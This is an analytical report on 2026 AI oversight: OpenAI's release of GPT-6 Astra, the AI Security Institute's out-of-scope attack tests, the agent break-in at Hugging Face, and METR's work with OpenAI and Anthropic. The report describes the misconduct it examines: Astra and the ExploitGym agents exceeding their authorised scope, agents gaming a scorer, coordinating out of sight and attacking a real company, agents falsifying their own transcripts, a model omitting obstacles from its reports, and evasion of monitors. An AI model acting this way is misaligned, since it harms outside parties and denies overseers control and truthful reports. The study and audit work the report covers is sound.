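OpenAI gave the first public warning about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026. It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework.

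That summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release.

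The rollout began two days later. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. The public version refuses to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. OpenAI initially limited the advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and planned to offer them to more defenders later.

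Outsiders had little chance to object to the release because the system card came out the same day. Anyone who doubted the safeguards had two days and a summary to work with.

### What the institute found

The institute modelled its test on recent incidents. It gave Astra difficult hacking tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in a setting where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The test was fully simulated, with other language models generating the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra could not reach any real system. The institute also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such attacks.

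Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the institute ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5.5.

Clearer instructions removed most of the behaviour. In the system card, OpenAI reports the institute's finding that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out its use more explicitly. The 95% intervals, about 9% to 15% and 0.05% to 1.4% respectively, do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

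This suggests that Astra mostly treated silence as permission. But in a subset of runs that were more likely to produce the behaviour, it considered the limits of its task every time. It often asked for permission to go further and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

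The main limitation is evaluation awareness. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But the institute points out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding the limits set for them.

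### What OpenAI knew at release

The institute (AISI) published its post on the test on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. OpenAI had at least part of the finding by launch day, because the system card included it and Transformer discussed it in its launch coverage. The public record does not show when the institute first told OpenAI, or whether OpenAI had the 29.2% and 6.3% figures before release. The card's 12% is lower than 29.2%, so the later figures must come from different runs or a different way of counting.

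The card's section on the institute's tests also has no figure for Sol. Readers at launch could learn that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets, but not that it did so more often than its predecessor.

OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because its written reasoning contained less incriminating information and it could sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI was confident in releasing it anyway because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions in OpenAI's own tests, but it was less likely to do so in the institute's test.

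| What the model did | Tester | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack outside the task's scope | AI Security Institute | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Attacked planted targets during very hard hacking tasks | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer | OpenAI | 0% | 5% |
| Tried to get around a warning at work | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
| Misbehaved seriously in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.063% | 0.135% |
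| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |

(For what seems to be the same test with planted targets, the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, puts Sol's rate at 48%.)

Five of the six results favour Astra, including one from an outside evaluator. But Apollo had only three days, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra mentioned a suspected test in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model did so, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is reassuring, though the check covers only suspicions the models wrote down.

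Part of the gap in the institute's test may reflect skill, since a weaker model could attempt attacks just as often but complete fewer. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the institute found more attack activity of several kinds from Astra, not just more completed attacks.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the results fit a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which training removes particular bad behaviours without fixing their cause. One of its supporting claims, that minor misbehaviour is almost equally common in Astra and Sol, looks wrong, because the card gives 13.6% for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. OpenAI also built several of its tests after Astra's training finished, and it denies creating training exercises to match the test with planted targets. But OpenAI warns that this test covers only two planted services and is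 limited evidence about other tasks. Astra could have learned not to interfere with a test's own systems without learning to avoid interfering with other people's.

There is no public evidence that the institute's finding changed the release. OpenAI had announced its limits on hacking features and its new monitoring by 1 September, and it attributed them to the Critical rating and its own experience with the model. OpenAI may have made other changes privately. On 29 September, the day after the institute's post, it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra.

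The decision to release may still have been reasonable. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so its result applies to the model rather than the product customers use. But the institute warned that monitoring and sandboxing (confining a model to a sealed-off environment) may become less reliable as models improve.

### Who sets the threshold

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as a 29-page document with a rating system for AI risks. OpenAI wrote the thresholds, decides whether a model meets them, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and can rewrite the document. Outside testers can supply evidence for these decisions but don't take part in making them.

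A model can reach the Critical level for hacking if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal, even if it can't find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. The outside evidence on Astra shows that this classification depends heavily on which targets count as hardened.

Irregular, a private evaluator of hacking abilities, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI still rated the model Critical. It deserves some credit for this, because a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have used Irregular's result as an excuse.

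On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built to be much harder to attack than its earlier ranges. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

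But the network had no human defenders, and the institute had turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. It is therefore debatable whether Astra beat a hardened target.

Even an undisputed Critical rating does not rule out release. It requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI then asks whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That standard is even harder to measure than the threshold because it specifies no number or test.

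The concrete promises would be easier to audit. OpenAI reports that it encrypted Astra's checkpoints, monitored all of the model's internal work with software tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. These steps should leave records that two auditors would interpret the same way.

The company can also change the promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework for its own models, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause. The usual argument for such a change is that a developer that pauses alone loses ground to rivals who may be less careful, and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument, but it is strongest when a pause would be expensive, which is also when a pledge to pause is most needed.

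OpenAI gave different reasons for releasing a Critical model. It argued that its safeguards were sufficient and that defenders needed help to find and fix flaws. Its framework already allowed release on those terms, so it did not have to break or rewrite a rule. Auditors checking either company against its framework therefore need to record which version applied, what had changed since the previous version, and how much was left to the company's judgement. Otherwise a company could pass by loosening the rule shortly before the audit.

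### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for accurately reporting to users the work it had done, Eastern Eye reports.

The first of these problems closely resembles one the institute had found in GPT-6 Astra. The institute's work may have made OpenAI more alert to it, but the company credited its own tests. The internal finding stopped a release, while the institute's similar finding had no visible effect on the release of GPT-6 Astra.

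There are several possible reasons for the difference. GPT-6.1 may have behaved worse, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI's explanation didn't include test scores. OpenAI also probably had less to lose by canceling it, since it was an update and customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. By late September, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had interacted inappropriately with American and Australian government websites, so another model that exceeded its authority would have been especially embarrassing.

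GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it described its work. Accurate reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be far better than GPT-6.1. But OpenAI has not published its standard for release, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met it or OpenAI lowered it.

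The institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 on Zero Energy, and the public again saw the result only after the release, this time two weeks later. OpenAI replied that the released version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### Sanctions that a company imposes on itself

By sanctioning itself, OpenAI lost weeks of training, restricted features that some customers would have paid for, and went nearly two months without the update it had planned. A company can act faster than a regulator because it sees problems first and doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court.

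Deterrence depends partly on the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty, and here the company that might be punished sets both. It can easily be strict when a delay does little harm to its business, but it has a reason to be lenient when a rival is ahead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A safety team that wanted another month would have had to argue against that commercial pressure, though the timing doesn't show that the pressure decided the release.

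Sanctions are therefore "partly met" for OpenAI's release decisions as a whole, because the company faced consequences only when it chose to accept them. For the institute's finding on GPT-6 Astra, the public record supports only a rating of "not met".

Outside sanctions could make developers less willing to give testers access or let them publish. OpenAI printed the institute's unfavourable finding in its own system card when doing so carried no legal penalty. A law that attached a penalty to such findings would also have to guarantee testers' access and their right to publish.

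## The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in

Less than two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI decided for itself how long to pause training afterwards, but outside investigators and then government lawyers also became involved.

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave each other messages in an internal software library, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It found that the agents had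 accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, published the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August 2026. Greenblatt worked on a contract with METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the two originally planned.

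OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and it set the period they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report gives 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything they read dates from 7 July or later.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six, such as what the agents did, why, and whether they tried to conceal it, resembled questions METR had just proposed for any investigation of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. This was a fair question, since 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, but it was also the one most likely to move some of the blame away from OpenAI.

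The agreement excluded the questions an auditor of OpenAI would ask first: whether its safeguards were adequate, how far the agents got into its own systems, and whether its fixes would work. The investigators also could not examine whether the break-in was part of a pattern, even though OpenAI had disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings and suggest improvements, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

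METR took no payment, as in its other evaluations, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

### Checking that the records were complete

The investigators depended on OpenAI for evidence, so they had to find out how much of it they were getting. Their main sources were the contents of the message board and transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

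| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 280 selected transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million message-board entries | Hardly any time to study the full message board |
| 5 and 6 August | Answers about how it had selected the data, and more computing capacity | The transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search and partly overlapping with the first set | Somewhat under 10% of the activity on the board |

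The team discovered the gap in the transcripts by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts' coverage was roughly 30%, and invited the team back to read a fuller set.

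With that set, the investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and found the agent behind 99 and the exact action behind 93. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample supports, because the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%. The check also couldn't cover messages that agents exchanged off the board, which the investigators believe were a small minority.

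Like the back-checks in Gujarat, this was a random test of records that the investigators had not produced themselves. It also changed the findings. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to make it look as if they had run a different command. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained this kind of falsification. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

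### AI agents as investigators

Nobody could have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators checked by hand where they could. In one case, an agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. In another, an agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

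GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, when one agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, Sol failed to make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The researchers did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

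A model from another developer would have reduced this conflict of interest, though it might also have missed things. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* raised the idea in comments on the forum LessWrong and asked whether OpenAI had allowed it.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased many other passages and marked where they had done so. They stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. They did not see OpenAI's report before both were published on the same day.

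The investigators also admit to pressure that would not appear in any contract. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

One LessWrong commenter argues that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and wants investigators to have the kind of access that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. Another points out that OpenAI twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate. Both have a point, because OpenAI shared records generously within the agreed limits, but those limits were the ones it wanted.

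Independence is therefore "partly met". Disclosure is close to "met" for the questions the team could ask, because the team published its methods, its errors and a dated account of each visit.

### What an investigation can establish after the harm

Pre-release testers have to guess whether a model would behave the same way outside the test. Here the agents attacked a real company while taking a test, so there is no need to guess whether they would have stopped short of a real target.

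The transcripts also helped to explain the agents' motives. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its side and inferred that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI's records included the agents' reasoning, which suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway. The investigators found only three to six cases in all the transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

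A short test of one model at a time would probably have missed how the agents worked together. They shared discoveries, assigned each other work and sometimes sacrificed their own chances of completing a task in order to gather information for the group.

It is much harder to learn from a single incident how often such behaviour would occur. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them, or 6% at most, used the message board. But of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part. The first rate is low partly because most agents may never have found the board, and the second is high partly because agents already on the board had met others that were cheating. Neither rate predicts what an agent would do in a different setting.

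Transcripts also can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had changed one condition, such as removing the impossible tasks. Finding out requires experiments. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes telling the model that researchers will watch it closely and seeing whether it misbehaves less. If it did, it probably knew that they would object. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't question it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but OpenAI could have allowed a few supervised experiments.

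### What earlier tests had covered

Outside testers had already seen the tendency to cheat that was behind the break-in. In April 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat the test's scoring system in about 1% to 2% of attempts during a three-week test before release, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. Shortly before the break-in, METR also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often.

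But these tests covered models that OpenAI planned to sell. It never intended to release the main model in the attack, so pre-release testing gave nobody an occasion to examine it. The danger also came from the setting: thousands of agents running for days, shared internal software, and a way out to the internet.

Government testers had also worked on the security of OpenAI's agents, but their work was meant to protect users from outsiders who hijack an agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre found a way for an attacker to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent, a consumer product. That work doesn't protect outsiders from the developer's own agents.

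The closest earlier assessment was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. But the assessment period ended on 16 March, about two months before OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards. Frequent or continuous assessments would have had a better chance of detecting this behaviour.

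### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate review from 21 July to 11 August, which found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring of its agents. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but its employees accompanied them on site and its devices never left the premises, CNA reports.

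This access was in some ways deeper than what the Hugging Face investigators had, but the public learned much less. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood published only a broad summary, on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose what it had removed. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the reviewers said the pilot was never meant to provide full public transparency.

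OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. There was good reason to keep most of the report private, because details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent. But this did not justify hiding that a redaction exists or leaving the fixes unchecked. The reviewers could have checked the fixes and said in one sentence whether they worked, without explaining how.

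This review's rating for disclosure is "partly met". METR and Redwood expect future reviews to be more open. METR is also one of the four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November.

### The federal inquiry and California's lawsuit

Neither review could impose a penalty, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might eventually do so. The FTC is examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have broken the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The incident probably made the inquiry more urgent.

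In mid-October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC had not announced any violation or penalty when it confirmed the inquiry on 30 September.

California went further. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out two legal claims:

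- **Unfair competition.** California law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

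Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the investigators' timeline partly supports him. On 4 July, agents overloaded OpenAI's internal software library, and it stopped working. OpenAI started a security investigation, paused some tests, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the library with a clean copy. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were using the new copy to exchange messages. OpenAI had a warning and tried to act on it, and a court may have to decide whether it tried hard enough.

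California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents the state mentions as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be about $400,000, roughly the value of the computing the investigators used. Courts can count violations in other ways, so the total could be far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order requiring secure test environments and better monitoring. Those demands probably matter more than the penalties to a company valued at over a trillion dollars.

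OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cited the independent report as evidence of OpenAI's openness, but its authors had no permission to assess the safeguards at issue in the case. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

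The sanctions criterion is "partly met" for the break-in. OpenAI may face a penalty it did not choose, but only because officials decided to pursue a highly public incident. No rule tied a penalty to the investigators' findings.

The FTC planned to request information from METR as well as from the companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which cites CBS News. A company's lawyers might reasonably ask why the company should give an evaluator records that could later reach an enforcement agency.

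But officials can get at least some of the same information without an evaluator. California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported only 27. The investigators from METR and Redwood had agreed not to ask whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern.

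## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement in which six METR employees work inside the company with much the same access as its own risk assessors. The arrangement is broader than the one OpenAI had offered the Hugging Face investigators. By the time of the announcement, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety arguments for a year and had become more critical of them.

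### A year of reviewing risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it estimates how much danger its models pose and explains why. In a 2025 pilot report, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. METR could therefore see what Anthropic had withheld from the public, and it found the redactions justified on balance. But METR also admitted that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

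In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR assessed both versions. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The next review, in May, was much less favourable. It dealt with the risk that AI would speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities appeared suddenly. METR (2026) thought Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff, which METR considered too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large speedup well before AI could do all the research by itself.

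Much of Anthropic's evidence was private. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of the report.

Anthropic had no obligation to act on the criticism. Its Responsible Scaling Policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full public review of its risk reports, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The next report, published on 14 August, ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly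 faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that research.

### The argument over who may publish

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. As part of this effort, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work on a developer's premises with access to its internal systems. Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence".

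As recently as 5 October, both companies were privately asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. This approval power is hard to reconcile with a right to publish "without editorial control".

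The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take their secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR signed an agreement with OpenAI in November, so if Anthropic adopted the second rule, it can hardly apply to whole organisations, though it might apply to individual staff.

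Both measures would have drawbacks. Banning evaluators from working for two developers would make each evaluator more dependent on one company, and an employee worried about a safety problem may say less with a colleague listening.

On 14 October METR proposed its own terms for working with developers, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These terms are modest, because a developer could still withhold information as long as the evaluator could tell readers that it had done so. In September evaluators had published an open letter with a broader list of minimum conditions, including protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

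### The terms announced on 15 October

Anthropic gave the six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the models' technical design), according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require "narrowly defined redactions", and METR can publicly question them as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. METR said its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

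Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

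Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face. It named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October, Anthropic said all its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

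The reasonable case for tiers is that a company takes a risk when it gives an outsider access to its secrets, so it will want to see how the outsider handles a small amount of information first. But Anthropic decides who moves up. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has a reason to avoid displeasing the company whose report it is reviewing. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem when they depended on the plants for repeat business.

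METR has already reached the top tier, so it has less to gain from a favourable review and more to lose from an unfavourable one. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

Excluding legally privileged information could matter most after an accident. If a company's lawyers direct its internal investigation, much of what the company learns may become privileged, and METR would have no right to see it. Excluding model architecture makes more commercial sense, though it may hide some of the reasons a model is improving.

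The arrangement rates "partly met" on unannounced access, where it does better than a standard pre-deployment test. METR's staff can look at many internal systems without waiting for a launch, so Anthropic can't prepare for a single known date. But Anthropic knows who the evaluators are and which systems they can open. The arrangement also rates "partly met" on independence, because METR controls its conclusions but Anthropic chose METR and set the limits of its access.

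### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR published its most detailed assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Amodei's pledge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the company's commitment to embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment's terms also differed, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

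METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's report at length, lists the evidence METR received, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, records of how much code staff produced, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on agreed subjects, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

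METR stated its confidence separately for each finding:

| Question | METR's answer | How sure METR was |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving at well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast | Very uncertain; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |
| How fast have benchmark scores grown since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast | 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times |
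| Did faster growth in training compute (computing power) cause the speedup? | No | Confident |
| Did AI cause it? | Mostly, in October 2026 | Significant uncertainty; other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025 |
| Will anything stop further progress in the next 12 months? | METR saw no major obstacle | Not confident; its view changed several times |

METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the current speedup, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

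Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The polls took little effort to answer, and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. For example, if AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would still need about half as much time as before (45% + 55% ÷ 12), so they would work only about twice as fast overall.

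The benchmark result has firmer support, but it uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate how much better the models are at ordinary research. Anthropic may also have improved its models unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further, and noted that the index has sometimes understated the models' real-world effects.

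According to thezvi, most but not all of METR's researchers on the project came to believe that the pace had doubled, even though the team had not initially expected a large speedup. Their conclusion is a little more credible because it went against their expectations, but they could still have misinterpreted the evidence.

A test at a model's launch would have missed much of this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR's data covered three recent unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the speedup at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

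### The finding about Anthropic's own report

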